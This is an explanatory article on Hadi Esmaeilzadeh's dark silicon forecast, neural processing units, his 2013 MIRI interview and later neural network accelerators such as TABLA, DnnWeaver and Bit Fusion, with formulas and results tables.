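# Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on dark silicon and the limits of computing hardware scaling

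## Why chips ran short of power, and the 2011 forecast

Hadi Esmaeilzadeh is a computer architect who has taught at the University of California San Diego since 2017, and before that at the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to his UC San Diego faculty profile. He is the first author of a 2011 paper that forecast that power limits would force designers to leave a growing part of every processor switched off to keep the chip from overheating. Engineers call that part dark silicon. The paper forecast that it would make up more than half of the chip within five generations of manufacturing, and that adding processor cores, then the industry's main way of making computers faster, would deliver only a fraction of the expected gains.

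### From faster clocks to more cores

A processor chip is a piece of silicon with a very large number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which Esmaeilzadeh puts at 18 months. Manufacturers get each doubling by moving to a new process node, a manufacturing generation named after a length, such as 45 nanometres (nm). A new node shrinks a transistor's length and width to about 0.7 of their old values. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half, twice as many transistors fit in the same area.

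Twice the transistors need not mean twice the heat. The power that switching transistors draw follows the formula

P = αCV²f

where α is the share of transistors that switch in a clock cycle, C is their capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to switch them), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out how these quantities change when everything shrinks together. Capacitance falls to 0.7. Engineers can lower the voltage to 0.7 as well. Smaller transistors switch faster, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half of what it was, and twice as many transistors draw the same total power as before. This rule is Dennard scaling, and while it held, each node brought more transistors and faster ones on an unchanged electricity supply.

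The rule failed in the mid-2000s because designers could no longer lower the voltage enough with each generation. A transistor switches on above a certain threshold voltage, and the supply voltage cannot fall far unless the threshold falls too. But some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013), the magazine version of the forecast, dates the end of Dennard scaling to the 90 nm node. With V fixed, the relative power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor therefore draws as much power as its larger predecessor, and twice as many transistors draw twice the power.

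Chips could not handle that increase in power because each has a power budget, the most power it can dissipate without overheating, which datasheets give as thermal design power (TDP). Taylor (2012) writes in *Is Dark Silicon Useful?* that by 2004 desktop makers could not remove more than about 100 watts without great expense. So at each new node, designers have to leave half of the transistors off, run all of them at half the speed they are capable of, or settle for something in between.

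Intel had been raising clock speeds by splitting the handling of each instruction into more steps, from 12 in the Pentium III to 31 in a late version of the Pentium 4. In 2004 it abandoned that approach and turned to multicore scaling, which raises performance by giving each new generation of chips more processor cores, each able to run its own stream of instructions. Esmaeilzadeh dates the "multicore era" from that decision in his interview with Muehlhauser, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013).

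More cores help only with work that a programmer can divide. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel and the parallel part runs S times faster, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/S).

A program that is 90% parallel runs 8.8 times faster on 64 cores than on one, and no number of cores will make it ten times faster, because the other 10% can't be split among them. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The computer architect Hennessey (2020) lists it and the end of Dennard scaling as two separate obstacles to multicore performance. Their interaction makes that performance hard to forecast.

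*Conservation Cores* (Venkatesh, Sampson and colleagues, 2010) had already described a "utilization wall", a power limit on how much of a chip can run at full speed at one time. Taylor, who worked on that paper, gives the example of a 65 nm chip with four cores running at 1.8 GHz. Two nodes later, at 32 nm, sixteen such cores fit in the same space, but because the voltage hasn't fallen, the power budget allows only twice the original activity. The designer can run four cores at 3.6 GHz and leave twelve dark, run eight at 1.8 GHz and leave eight dark, or run all sixteen at 0.9 GHz. Taylor calls silicon that runs below its full speed "dim".

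### How the model works

Nobody had worked out how severe the power shortage would be for real programs on the best chip anyone could design. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) calculated it in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* by combining models of transistors, single cores and whole chips. They asked whether processors five nodes after 45 nm would have 32 times the performance of those sold in 2008, the result of five doublings.

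They used two transistor forecasts, an optimistic one from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's own projections, and a conservative one from Shekhar Borkar of Intel. Under Dennard scaling, a given core's power should fall to 1/32 (0.03) of its original value over five nodes. In the ITRS forecast it falls only to 0.12, with the clock running 3.85 times as fast. In Borkar's it falls to 0.22, with the clock running 1.34 times as fast. Since about 32 times as many cores fit in the same area at 8 nm, a chip with every core running would draw nearly four times its power budget on the ITRS figures and seven times on Borkar's.

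For cores, the question was how much area and power a core of a given speed needs. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues surveyed 152 real processors, from an early Pentium at 600 nm to Intel's Nehalem at 45 nm. They then fitted a power curve to 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nm, taking power from the datasheets, and an area curve to measurements from photographs of four designs. Speed, written q, is a core's score on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of test programs. The curves run along the Pareto frontier, meaning the edge of the data where no existing core was as fast for less power, or for less area:

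P(q) = 0.0002q³ + 0.0009q² + 0.3859q − 0.0301 (watts)

A(q) = 0.0152q² + 0.0265q + 7.4393 (square millimetres)

By these formulas, a core scoring 10 needs about 4 watts and 9 mm², and a core scoring 30 needs about 18 watts and 22 mm². Tripling the speed takes more than four times the power but only about 2.4 times the area. Earlier studies had treated a core's power as proportional to its size, which made it impossible to separate the power limit from the area limit. The transistor forecasts then shift both curves to each later node.

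For whole chips, the model fixes the budget at 125 watts and 111 mm², which is what the four cores of a Nehalem chip used at 45 nm, leaving out the large shared caches. In the simplest layout, with identical cores, the number that a designer can use is

N = min(area budget / A(q), power budget / P(q)).

Power or area, whichever runs out first, limits the number of cores. The paper uses the Core 2 Duo T9900 as an example. At 45 nm, one of its cores draws 15.63 watts and covers 22.3 mm². Scaled to 8 nm by the ITRS figures, it draws 1.88 watts and covers 0.71 mm². The power budget then allows only 67 cores, although the area would hold about 156. Those 67 cores fill about 48 of the 111 mm² available for cores, leaving about 57% of it dark. With Borkar's power figure, the budget allows only 36 cores and about 77% of the area is dark. Even the ITRS case requires this core to run at 11.78 GHz,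 and the paper describes power efficiency of that order as unlikely.

To get from core counts to speed, the team used PARSEC, a collection of 12 parallel programs for jobs such as pricing options, encoding video and simulating fluids. Between 75% and 99.99% of the work in each can run in parallel. The parallel part runs at

min(N × (freq / CPI) × η, BW / (r × m × b)).

The left-hand term multiplies the number of cores by the instructions each can complete per second (clock frequency over cycles per instruction) and by η, the share of time a core is not waiting for memory. The right-hand term is the limit set by memory bandwidth. It divides the bandwidth BW by the data traffic per instruction, which is the product of r, the share of instructions that use memory, m, how often the nearest cache lacks the data, and b, the bytes fetched each time. Amdahl's law then combines the parallel and serial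 parts into a speedup over the quad-core Nehalem.

The search covered 100 core designs along the frontier, in CPU-like chips (a few fast cores with large caches) and GPU-like ones (many slow cores running many threads). Each kind came in four layouts: identical cores, one large core beside many small ones, the same mix with either the large core or the small ones powered at any moment, and small cores that can fuse into a large one. For every combination, the team added cores until the area or power ran out, or until doubling the core count would gain less than 10%. They counted the leftover core area as dark.

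Because of that last rule, the measured "dark" area goes beyond the definition and also includes silicon that the chip had enough power to run but the programs couldn't use.

### What the model forecast

Under the ITRS projections, 21% of the core area would be dark at 22 nm, which the paper dated to 2012, and more than 50% would be dark at 8 nm. The speedups at 8 nm were as follows.

| Result at 8 nm, relative to 45 nm | Conservative (Borkar) | Optimistic (ITRS) |
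|---|---|---|
| Year the 2011 paper assigns to 8 nm | 2018 | 2024 |
| Average speedup, best chip for each program | 3.7× | 7.9× |
| Average speedup, GPU-like chips only | 2.4× | 2.7× |
| Largest speedup on any one program | 10.9× | 46.6× |
| Speedup from doubling at every node | 32× | 32× |

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe the shortfall under optimistic assumptions as a "nearly 24-fold gap", a phrase others have repeated, but 24 is the difference between the hoped-for 32× speedup and the forecast 7.9×. The hoped-for chip is about four times as fast as the forecast one, or nearly nine times as fast on the conservative figures. The annual rate for the same 7.9× speedup also depends on the end date. It is 16% in the 2011 paper, which spreads the speedup over the years to 2024, and 23% in the 2013 version, which assumes that 8 nm arrives in 2018.

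To separate the effects of limited power and limited parallelism, the team varied one at a time, using the ITRS figures at 8 nm. With power held at 125 watts and every program made 99% parallel, most programs reached a speedup of only about 15×. With the programs unchanged and the power budget raised as high as 500 watts, eight of the twelve still sped up by no more than 10×. Only four had enough parallelism to keep up with doubling even in principle. In the 2013 version, the team therefore named limited parallelism as the primary contributor to the performance gap, and also found that 35 cores deliver 90% of the speedup that 442 cores would.

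Power, the subject of the paper's title, is therefore the smaller limit for most of these programs. It becomes the main limit when software is highly parallel, and the speedup then depends heavily on which transistor forecast is right. In a simpler calculation using only Amdahl's law, highly parallel software reached a speedup of 59× with the ITRS figures, well above the 32× target, and 11.3× with Borkar's.

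Nvidia was already selling a graphics chip, Fermi, with 512 cores, far more than the optimum for general programs in the team's model. To explain the discrepancy, the team applied the model to ray tracing, a graphics task in which a computer follows the paths of light rays, nearly all of them independent of one another. The best design at 8 nm had 4,864 cores, and only 8% of the core area was dark. The transistors and the 125-watt limit were the same, so the forecast of a half-dark chip depended on the type of program and did not hold for tasks that split into thousands of similar pieces.

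Most of the model's simplifications make it overestimate the performance of multicore chips. It ignores the time cores spend coordinating with each other and the power drawn by the memory system and other parts outside the cores. Its speedups were too high for all but two benchmarks when compared with measurements from a four-core Pentium 4 machine and simulations of a GPU. This supports treating 7.9× as an upper limit, but only under the model's assumptions that every future chip uses cores on the 45 nm frontier and has a fixed budget of 125 watts. The limit would not apply if a designer found a core with much better speed per watt, or if a customer were willing to pay for more cooling. Esmaeilzadeh and his coauthors acknowledged the first possibility when they called for architectures "well past" the existing frontier.

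They also drew a bolder, economic conclusion. New process nodes are expensive to develop, and sales of faster chips fund them. If extra transistors no longer make chips much faster, there may not be enough money to develop the next node, and Moore's law could end before manufacturers hit any physical limit. In the 2011 paper, they warned that this could happen in "as few as three to five years", and suggested that the multicore era might be over by 2014. This forecast did not come from their model, which does not include prices.

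*Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, reprinted the paper in revised form in February 2013. In an accompanying commentary, *Is dark silicon real?*, the computer architect Bose (2013) noted that chip designers had known of a "power wall" for over a decade, but still called the work "a landmark paper".

### Slow silicon instead of dark silicon

Three engineers at Purdue University disputed the word "must" in the definition. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, argued that designers could keep every core on and let all of them run more slowly at each new node. (They also trace the term "dark silicon" to Mike Muller, then chief technology officer of the chip designer ARM.)

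Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues excluded designs that slow only the clock. They reasoned that such designs are never the best choice, because lowering voltage and frequency together saves far more power for the same loss of speed. The Purdue researchers replied that this holds only while the voltage can still be lowered. Once it reaches its minimum, slowing the clock is the only option left, so those slow designs also belong on the frontier.

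The benefit of slower cores depends on how much time a program spends waiting for memory. Main memory takes roughly the same time to respond at any clock speed, so a core that spends most of its time waiting loses little by slowing down. Suppose a program spends 80% of its time waiting for memory, a figure the Purdue authors derive from typical values. Halving the clock speed doubles the computing time from 20% to 40% of the original total, so the program takes 1.2 times as long. It also halves the core's power use, which frees enough power to run a second slow core. Together, the two slow cores do 2/1.2, or about 1.7 times, the work of one fast core. If the program never waited for memory, the two slow cores would do the same amount of work as the fast one.

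Simulations supported this. At 11 nm, using Borkar's conservative figures, the power budget covered either 16 of the 64 cores at 4.16 GHz, with the rest dark, or all 64 at 0.89 GHz. On six memory-heavy programs, including a web server and a transaction database, the 64 slow cores performed 81% better on average. They gave no gain on three programs that mostly compute. The advantage was still 74% with half the memory channels and 63% with faster memory. In a test at 22 nm, using cores that can reorder instructions to hide some of the wait for memory reduced the advantage from 39% to 23%.

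A single task takes longer because each core's clock runs 4.7 times slower than in the dark design. A proposed compromise for databases and web servers, with 20 cores at 2.48 GHz and extra cache, improved throughput by 29% and kept response times within about 10% under typical load.

This is a good objection to the claim that large parts of a chip have to be off, but a much weaker one to the claim that chips would fall short of their historical gains. Bin Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that the slow design still trailed a chip with unlimited power, by a wide margin at 11 nm. A core at 0.89 GHz also doesn't help with the serial part of a program, which accounted for much of the shortfall in the PARSEC results. In *New Trends in Dark Silicon*, Henkel, Khdr and colleagues challenged the definition for a different reason. They argue that silicon has to stay dark because heat concentrates in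 parts of the chip, which a single power figure for the whole chip does not capture. Their own predictions are less severe.

By 2013 Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had written that they did not consider half-dark chips "ideal or even desirable", and that "in our view smaller chips are more likely". They repeated their argument that slowing the clock alone is never optimal. Taylor doubted that smaller chips were the likely outcome. If a processor that sells for $200 contains $10 of silicon, halving the chip saves $5, halving it again saves $2.50, and the costs of packaging and testing stay the same. A smaller chip drawing the same power also runs hotter. A competitor who found a use for the spare transistors would win the sale. One such use was specialised circuits, each far more efficient at one job than a general-purpose core and switched on only for that job. Taylor thought no single remedy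 ideal, and expected designers to combine specialised circuits with smaller chips, dimmed cores and new kinds of transistor.

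## 2012 and 2013: neural processing units and the MIRI interview

A circuit built for one job can be about a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose processor doing the same job. But programs are too numerous and change too quickly for anyone to design a circuit for each. In 2012 Esmaeilzadeh and three collaborators proposed a way for a single circuit to provide some of that efficiency for many programs, if small errors in the results were acceptable.

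### Which programs tolerate errors

Approximate computing means accepting a bounded error in a program's results to save time and energy. In *Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs*, Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues (2012) list image rendering, signal processing, data mining, robotics and speech recognition among the tasks that can tolerate such error. Esmaeilzadeh later told Muehlhauser that some programs start from noisy sensor readings, so their results are never exact, while others, such as web search, have several acceptable answers. He added that people don't always want accuracy, and gave the example of a company that had become worth a billion dollars "by making your pictures worse".

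Even in these programs, only some of the code can be inexact. If a photo filter gets the brightness of a pixel slightly wrong, nobody will notice, but if it gets the pixel's memory address wrong, the program may crash. A compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) can't determine how much error the user will accept, so the programmer has to mark the code that can be inexact.

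### How the neural processing unit works

The team's neural processing unit (NPU) is a small neural network circuit, attached to a processor core, that imitates a piece of ordinary program code. The industry now uses the name for any neural network accelerator, but this one was meant for programs that had mostly nothing to do with machine learning. The network consists of layers of simple elements called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds up the products and puts the sum through an S-shaped function, the sigmoid:

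y = sigmoid(Σ xᵢwᵢ)

Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to those in a set of examples. Because every imitated function becomes the same kind of calculation, one circuit can serve many different programs.

One of the team's test programs finds the edges in a picture with a Sobel filter, which estimates how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. The program's central function takes the brightness values of a 3×3 block of pixels and returns one number. The programmer marks this function for approximation. It qualifies because it runs once for every pixel, tolerates error, has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and neither reads nor changes any other data. The code that fetches each block stays exact.

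The compiler then runs the program on a sample picture and records the function's inputs and outputs. A single picture of 512×512 pixels provides 262,144 examples. The compiler trains networks on 70% of the examples and tests them on the rest. It tries 30 layouts, with one or two middle layers of up to 32 neurons each, and selects one mainly for accuracy, then for speed. The network selected for the Sobel function has nine inputs, eight middle neurons and one output.

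Finally, the compiler replaces each call to the function with instructions that send the nine numbers to the NPU and collect the answer. The NPU divides the neurons among eight small processing engines. Queues connect it directly to the core, because a slow connection would use up the time saved. When the team raised the connection's delay from 1 clock cycle to 16 in each direction, the average speedup across all their test programs fell from 2.3× to 1.8×.

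On a picture the compiler had not used for training, the edge detector's output differed from the exact result by 3.44% on average. The program ran 1.9 times as fast and used less than half the energy. Even an NPU that took no time would have made it only 2.5 times as fast, because the rest of the program would still run on the core.

Over six programs, the average speedup was 2.3× and the average energy saving 3.0×, with a quality loss of at most 9.6%. A program that calculates the joint angles of a robot arm sped up the most, running 11.1 times as fast because the network replaced nearly all of it. K-means, a method of sorting data into groups, did worst, running 24% slower because the network needed 84 multiplications to replace a function of only 26 machine instructions. Running the networks as software on the ordinary core made the programs about 20 times slower on average, so the gain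 depends entirely on the special circuit.

These figures come from simulations of a 45 nm processor, and the team chose programs that tolerate error. Even if the 2.3× figure is accurate, it is a one-time gain worth little more than one of the five doublings in the dark silicon forecast. In that forecast, performance fell two doublings short of the five under optimistic assumptions and three short under conservative ones.

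### The analog version

A digital circuit needs thousands of transistors to multiply and add, while an analog circuit can do both using basic electrical laws. *General-Purpose Code Acceleration with Limited-Precision Analog Computation* (St. Amant, Yazdanbakhsh et al., 2014), which Esmaeilzadeh co-wrote, describes a version of the NPU that works this way. The circuit turns each input into a current and each weight into a resistance, and the voltage across the resistor is their product. It then converts these voltages back into currents, which add up when they flow into the same wire. An analog neuron with eight inputs needs about 11,000 transistors, compared with 72,000 for a digital one.

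The drawback is low precision. An analog circuit represents a number as a level within a narrow range of voltage or current. Using more bits per number packs more levels into the same range, until noise makes them hard to tell apart. The energy needed to convert between analog and digital also grows exponentially with the number of bits. The team settled on 8 bits per number and eight inputs per neuron, whereas the 2012 design had used 32-bit numbers.

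They used training to make up for some of the lost precision. The compiler first trains a network at full precision. It then rounds the values to 8 bits, measures the resulting error, uses it to correct the full-precision weights, and repeats the process.

The analog NPU achieved an average speedup of 3.7× and an energy saving of 6.3×, compared with 2.5× and 5.1× for an 8-bit digital NPU on the same simulated processor. The analog circuit itself used a twelfth of the digital one's energy, but most of the remaining energy went to the processor core, and a better NPU can't reduce that.

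| Program | Speedup, digital (2012) | Error, digital (2012) | Speedup, analog (2014) | Error, analog (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform (signal processing) | 3.6× | 7.2% | 1.3× | 4.1% |
| Robot arm angles | 11.1× | 7.5% | 11.0× | 9.4% |
| Testing whether 3D triangles intersect | 1.7× | 7.3% | 6.3× | 19.7% |
| JPEG image compression | 1.6× | 9.6% | 1.9× | 8.4% |
| K-means grouping | 0.8× | 6.2% | 0.8× | 7.3% |
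| Sobel edge detection | 1.9× | 3.4% | 3.1× | 5.2% |
| Option pricing | not tested | not tested | 24.5× | 10.2% |

The two sets of speedups are not strictly comparable, because the simulated processors differ. The 2014 average is also much higher because of the option pricing program, which was new that year. Without it, the analog average is about 2.8×.

The triangle test, which comes from 3D games, gave the wrong answer almost one time in five. The analog circuit caused only a small part of this error, since a fully digital network with the same layout had an error of 17.7% in the 2014 tests. That layout had an error of 7.3% in 2012. Evidently the layout alone doesn't determine how well a network imitates a function, which makes it hard to guarantee a certain quality.

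In *RETROSPECTIVE*, St. Amant, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2023) judged that some of the risks they had taken were justified. They noted that when they wrote the original paper, computer architects had not yet widely embraced machine learning. They also wrote that "some of the promise" of analog computing "has yet to be fully realized".

### Errors on inputs nobody has tested

The main difficulty with both versions is that nobody can guarantee the quality of the result on a new input. The "bounded" error of approximate computing is, in this case, an average over test data. In the 2012 tests, up to 20% of a program's output elements, such as pixels, had an error of 10% or more. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee worst-case accuracy without trying every possible input. For the Sobel function, which takes nine 32-bit numbers, that would mean up to 2²⁸⁸ combinations.

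They suggested two remedies for future research to explore. The program could check whether an input lies within the range of values seen in training, and run the original code if it doesn't. Or it could occasionally run both the network and the original function, compare the answers, and retrain the network if the difference is too large. Both would help, but neither would catch every error. An unusual combination of ordinary values would pass the range check, and occasional comparisons would miss most individual errors.

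St. Amant and colleagues calculated that if a fifth of the calls fell back on the original code, the average speedup would drop from 3.7× to 2.1× and the energy saving from 6.3× to 2.5×. The speedup for option pricing would drop from 24.5× to 4.3×. Amdahl's law applies again here, because the calls to the original code can't be accelerated: 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/24.5) = 4.3.

More broadly, the 2012 team defended its approach by arguing that other approximation methods are just as unpredictable, and that rare large errors are acceptable if the application can tolerate them. That seems reasonable for a photo filter, but much less so for a robot arm working next to people.

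### The interview of October 2013

Muehlhauser interviewed Esmaeilzadeh for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. The interview is dated 21 October 2013, when Esmaeilzadeh had recently become an assistant professor at Georgia Tech. Muehlhauser asked about dark silicon and whether computing could keep getting cheaper.

Esmaeilzadeh began by contrasting the paper towel industry, which he called an industry of "replacement" because people buy more when they run out, with computing, an industry of "new possibilities" where people buy new computers because the new ones can do more. The capacity to carry out a million instructions per second cost about $5,000 in 1971 and about 4 cents by 2013, a 125,000-fold fall. The cost halved about every 2.5 years, somewhat slower than the 18-month doubling of transistors that he cites in the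 same answer.

In this account, falling prices let developers offer new products, people buy new computers to use them, and the sales pay for the next generation of chip manufacturing. Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that dark silicon threatens to break this cycle, and that scaling may then stop "not because of the physical limitations, but because of the economics".

The 2011 paper had already given this warning. The interview adds an explanation of why customers buy new computers, but no figures for development costs or sales. The argument also depends on customers continuing to buy general-purpose processors rather than other kinds of chip. If they would buy other chips that make good use of the transistors, the same cycle could continue with those.

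Muehlhauser asked whether anyone in the industry rejected the analysis. Esmaeilzadeh pointed out that other papers had cited it more than 200 times and that the *New York Times* had covered it, though neither fact shows that it was right. Some people in industry and academia did think the conclusions were too pessimistic. Esmaeilzadeh replied that several device physicists had confirmed that the problem at the transistor level was "very dire", and that the team's own preliminary measurements suggested that reality was worse than their projections. He gave no numbers for these measurements and added that time would tell.

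The interview puts the forecast at 23% growth a year, the rate that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave in the 2013 magazine version, and not the 16% of the 2011 paper. Both rates describe the same 7.9× speedup, spread over ten years or about fourteen:

7.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.23, and 7.9^(1/14) ≈ 1.16.

Over ten years, doubling at every node would have meant annual growth of 41%. The conservative forecast of 3.7×, which Esmaeilzadeh called more realistic, comes to 14%.

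Esmaeilzadeh named approximate computing and specialisation when asked how the industry might keep up the old trend. The NPU was the main example of approximate computing. For specialisation, Esmaeilzadeh favoured programmable accelerators such as GPUs and FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture). These accelerators are less efficient than a circuit built for one job but can be used for a whole class of programs.

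Muehlhauser also asked how likely a breakthrough in manufacturing or processor design was. Esmaeilzadeh gave no probability, but said that none of the technologies then in laboratories was ready to replace large-scale silicon manufacturing and that moving one from a prototype to industry would take considerable time. The dark silicon team had made the same point about quantum computers, brain-inspired chips and "bio-integration" in the magazine version.

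For the period after silicon, Esmaeilzadeh hoped to see general-purpose computers that use biological nervous tissue, but offered no evidence or timetable for them. Esmaeilzadeh was also enthusiastic about hybrids of analog and digital circuits, and the analog NPU of the following year was a step towards such a hybrid.

AI progress, timelines and risk do not come up in the interview. Neural networks are mentioned only as a way to make ordinary programs run more efficiently. Any conclusion about AI drawn from the interview is the reader's inference and should not be attributed to Esmaeilzadeh.

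### Why MIRI followed hardware trends

MIRI's reasons for interest in the subject appear in its other writing from the period. Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), which MIRI published five months before the interview, considers how to predict the arrival of advanced AI. It opens with several recent predictions, including the journalist Kevin Drum's that AI would match human intelligence by 2040. Drum reached that date by extrapolating hardware trends, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. Such a prediction depends on computers continuing to improve at the expected rate, which the dark silicon forecast called into question.

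Muehlhauser concluded that the date was very uncertain. According to AI Impacts' summary, he argued that surveys of experts are unreliable, better hardware is not enough without better software, and software may advance in jumps. On this view, a hardware slowdown would affect AI timelines but wouldn't determine them.

MIRI made the connection to dark silicon in May 2014, when Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) checked the popular belief that everything in computing improves exponentially in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. They found that clock speeds had stopped improving exponentially in 2004 and that memory per dollar was growing more slowly than before. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. They wrote that dark silicon "may slow" that trend but did not estimate by how much. Their data are compatible with Esmaeilzadeh's forecast because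 it was mostly about chips that did not exist yet.

MIRI was also interested in who had computing power and how fast they could get more. MIRI's *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)*, from February 2014, lists three questions that bear on strategy for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. How quickly could a government or company expand its computing capacity in a push to build AGI? If a government came to see AGI as a threat, how much computing could it restrict, and how fast? How much extra capacity could someone get immediately by running existing computers at full capacity?

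One finding from that project limits how much the dark silicon forecast can help with such questions. In research notes for MIRI, Naik (2014) cites estimates that general-purpose computers did 40% of the world's computation in 1986 but only 3% in 2007, with specialised chips doing the rest. Naik warns that nobody had independently checked the notes. If the estimates are roughly right, the 7.9× forecast covers only a small part of the world's computing, because it is for general-purpose processors running ordinary parallel programs. The power limit behind the forecast also applies to specialised chips, but they can do far more work per watt.

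## From 2014: chips for neural networks, and a paper on conscious AI

The 2012 neural processing unit used a neural network to imitate ordinary code, and nobody could guarantee how close the imitation would be. A program that is already a neural network doesn't have this problem, because there is no ordinary code to imitate. As more companies came to rely on machine learning, Esmaeilzadeh's group, the Alternative Computing Technologies Lab, turned to building hardware for it.

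In 2019, two years after moving from Georgia Tech to UC San Diego, Esmaeilzadeh became the first holder of UC San Diego's Halıcıoğlu Chair in Computer Architecture. In the university's announcement, *Computer Scientist Hadi Esmaeilzadeh Named Inaugural Holder of the Halıcıoğlu Chair* (2019), Esmaeilzadeh credits AI's progress to better processor design as well as better algorithms, and says the lab's main challenge is matching specialised hardware to algorithms that keep changing.

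### Generating the hardware automatically

Esmaeilzadeh had favoured FPGAs in the MIRI interview, but programming one well takes a hardware expert and a long time. Mahajan, Park and colleagues (2016), in *TABLA*, automated the job for a family of learning algorithms that differ in only one formula. Each algorithm has an objective function f, which measures how wrong a model with parameters W is on a training example X. Training repeats the step

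W(t+1) = W(t) − μ × ∂f(W(t), X)/∂W(t)

where μ sets the size of the step. The derivative, or gradient, points in the direction in which the error grows, so the step moves the parameters the opposite way. This procedure, stochastic gradient descent, is the same for linear regression, recommender systems and neural networks. Only f changes.

Hardware experts therefore need to design the circuits for the procedure only once, as templates. The programmer writes the gradient in fewer than 50 lines of code. For linear regression, the gradient is (WX − Y)X, where Y is the correct answer, plus a term that keeps the parameters small. TABLA breaks the formula down into additions and multiplications, chooses how many processing engines to build, and schedules each operation and memory access in advance. Unlike a general-purpose processor, the finished circuit spends no time or energy fetching and decoding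 instructions.

Mahajan and colleagues tested ten learning tasks on a $129 FPGA rated at 2 watts. On average, it was 2.9 times as fast as a four-core Intel Xeon processor and did 37.4 times as much work per watt. Nvidia's Tesla K40, a $5,499 GPU rated at 235 watts, was 18% faster than the FPGA, but the FPGA did 33.4 times as much work per watt. These results were measured on real hardware, unlike the simulated results for the 2012 NPU. The FPGA did worst on the larger of two neural networks, which trained 56% slower on it than on the Xeon because many of the network's operations had to wait for earlier ones. The paper won a Distinguished Paper award at HPCA, a leading computer architecture conference, according to Georgia Tech (2016).

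While TABLA trains models, DnnWeaver builds FPGA circuits that run deep neural networks already trained. Sharma, Park and colleagues describe it in *From High-Level Deep Neural Models to FPGAs* (2016). The main obstacle is memory, since some of these networks have far more parameters than an FPGA can store. The user describes the network's layers in the format of Caffe, a deep learning program popular at the time. DnnWeaver translates the description into a graph of operations, cuts each layer's work into slices that fit the chip's memory, and then adjusts a set of templates to suit the network and the FPGA. Experts spent a year optimising the templates, which run to more than 10,000 lines, but the user writes fewer than 300.

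For comparison, two master's students spent a month building a small network with a commercial tool that turns C-like code into circuits. Their version ran 19.7 times slower than DnnWeaver's on the same FPGA.

The averages over eight networks were as follows, with values above 1 favouring the FPGA.

| FPGA | Speed relative to Xeon | Speed relative to Tesla K40 | Work per watt relative to Xeon | Work per watt relative to Tesla K40 |
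|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zynq | 0.59× | 0.03× | 16.6× | 1.6× |
| Stratix V | 2.81× | 0.15× | 7.9× | 0.8× |
| Arria 10 | 5.94× | 0.33× | 13.9× | 1.3× |

The GPU was at least three times as fast as any of the FPGAs, and the FPGAs did at most 1.6 times as much work per watt as the GPU, compared with 33 times for TABLA. One likely reason is that deep networks contain enough parallel work to keep a GPU's thousands of cores busy, while several of the TABLA tasks were too small for that. The work-per-watt figures for the two larger FPGAs are somewhat pessimistic because the team used the chips' maximum rated power instead of measuring the power they drew. Sharma and colleagues recommend FPGAs for deep networks when power is limited, and GPUs when it is not. Power is limited on a small drone, for example, and the lab later used DnnWeaver 2.0 to track objects from a drone's camera.

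### Matching the bit width of each layer

Bit Fusion is a chip design whose circuits are fixed, unlike an FPGA's, but it can vary the bit width, meaning the number of binary digits used to store each number. The circuitry for a multiplication grows with the product of the two bit widths, so cutting both widths from 8 bits to 2 makes it about 16 times smaller. Sharma, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Bit Fusion*, found that on average 97.3% of the multiply-and-add operations in eight neural networks needed four bits or fewer, but the required width varied between networks and between layers. A chip with only 8-bit multipliers wastes most of its circuitry on a 2-bit layer, while one with only 2-bit multipliers can't run an 8-bit layer accurately.

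Bit Fusion builds large multipliers out of small ones, in the way that people do long multiplication one digit at a time. To multiply 11 by 6, which are 1011 and 0110 in binary, it splits each number into two 2-bit halves:

11 = 4 × 2 + 3 and 6 = 4 × 1 + 2.

Four small multipliers then work at the same time:

11 × 6 = 16 × (2 × 1) + 4 × (2 × 2) + 4 × (3 × 1) + (3 × 2) = 32 + 16 + 12 + 6 = 66.

Multiplying by 4 or 16 only requires shifting the binary digits two or four places to the left, which takes little circuitry. An 8-bit number has four 2-bit pieces, so multiplying two of them takes 4 × 4 = 16 small multiplications. Bit Fusion groups its 2-bit multipliers in blocks of 16. In each clock cycle, a block can do one 8-bit multiplication, four 4-bit ones or sixteen 2-bit ones, and the software changes the grouping between layers. Numbers with fewer bits also take up less memory, which saves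 a lot of energy because memory accesses used more than 80% of the total in the team's tests.

The team compared Bit Fusion with two other research designs for neural network chips, Eyeriss and Stripes. Eyeriss always uses 16-bit numbers. With the same area, clock speed and 45 nm process, Bit Fusion was 3.9 times as fast as Eyeriss and used 5.1 times less energy. Stripes can reduce the bit width of a network's weights but not of its inputs. Bit Fusion was 2.6 times as fast as Stripes and used 3.9 times less energy. These results come from circuit synthesis and simulation, not a manufactured chip.

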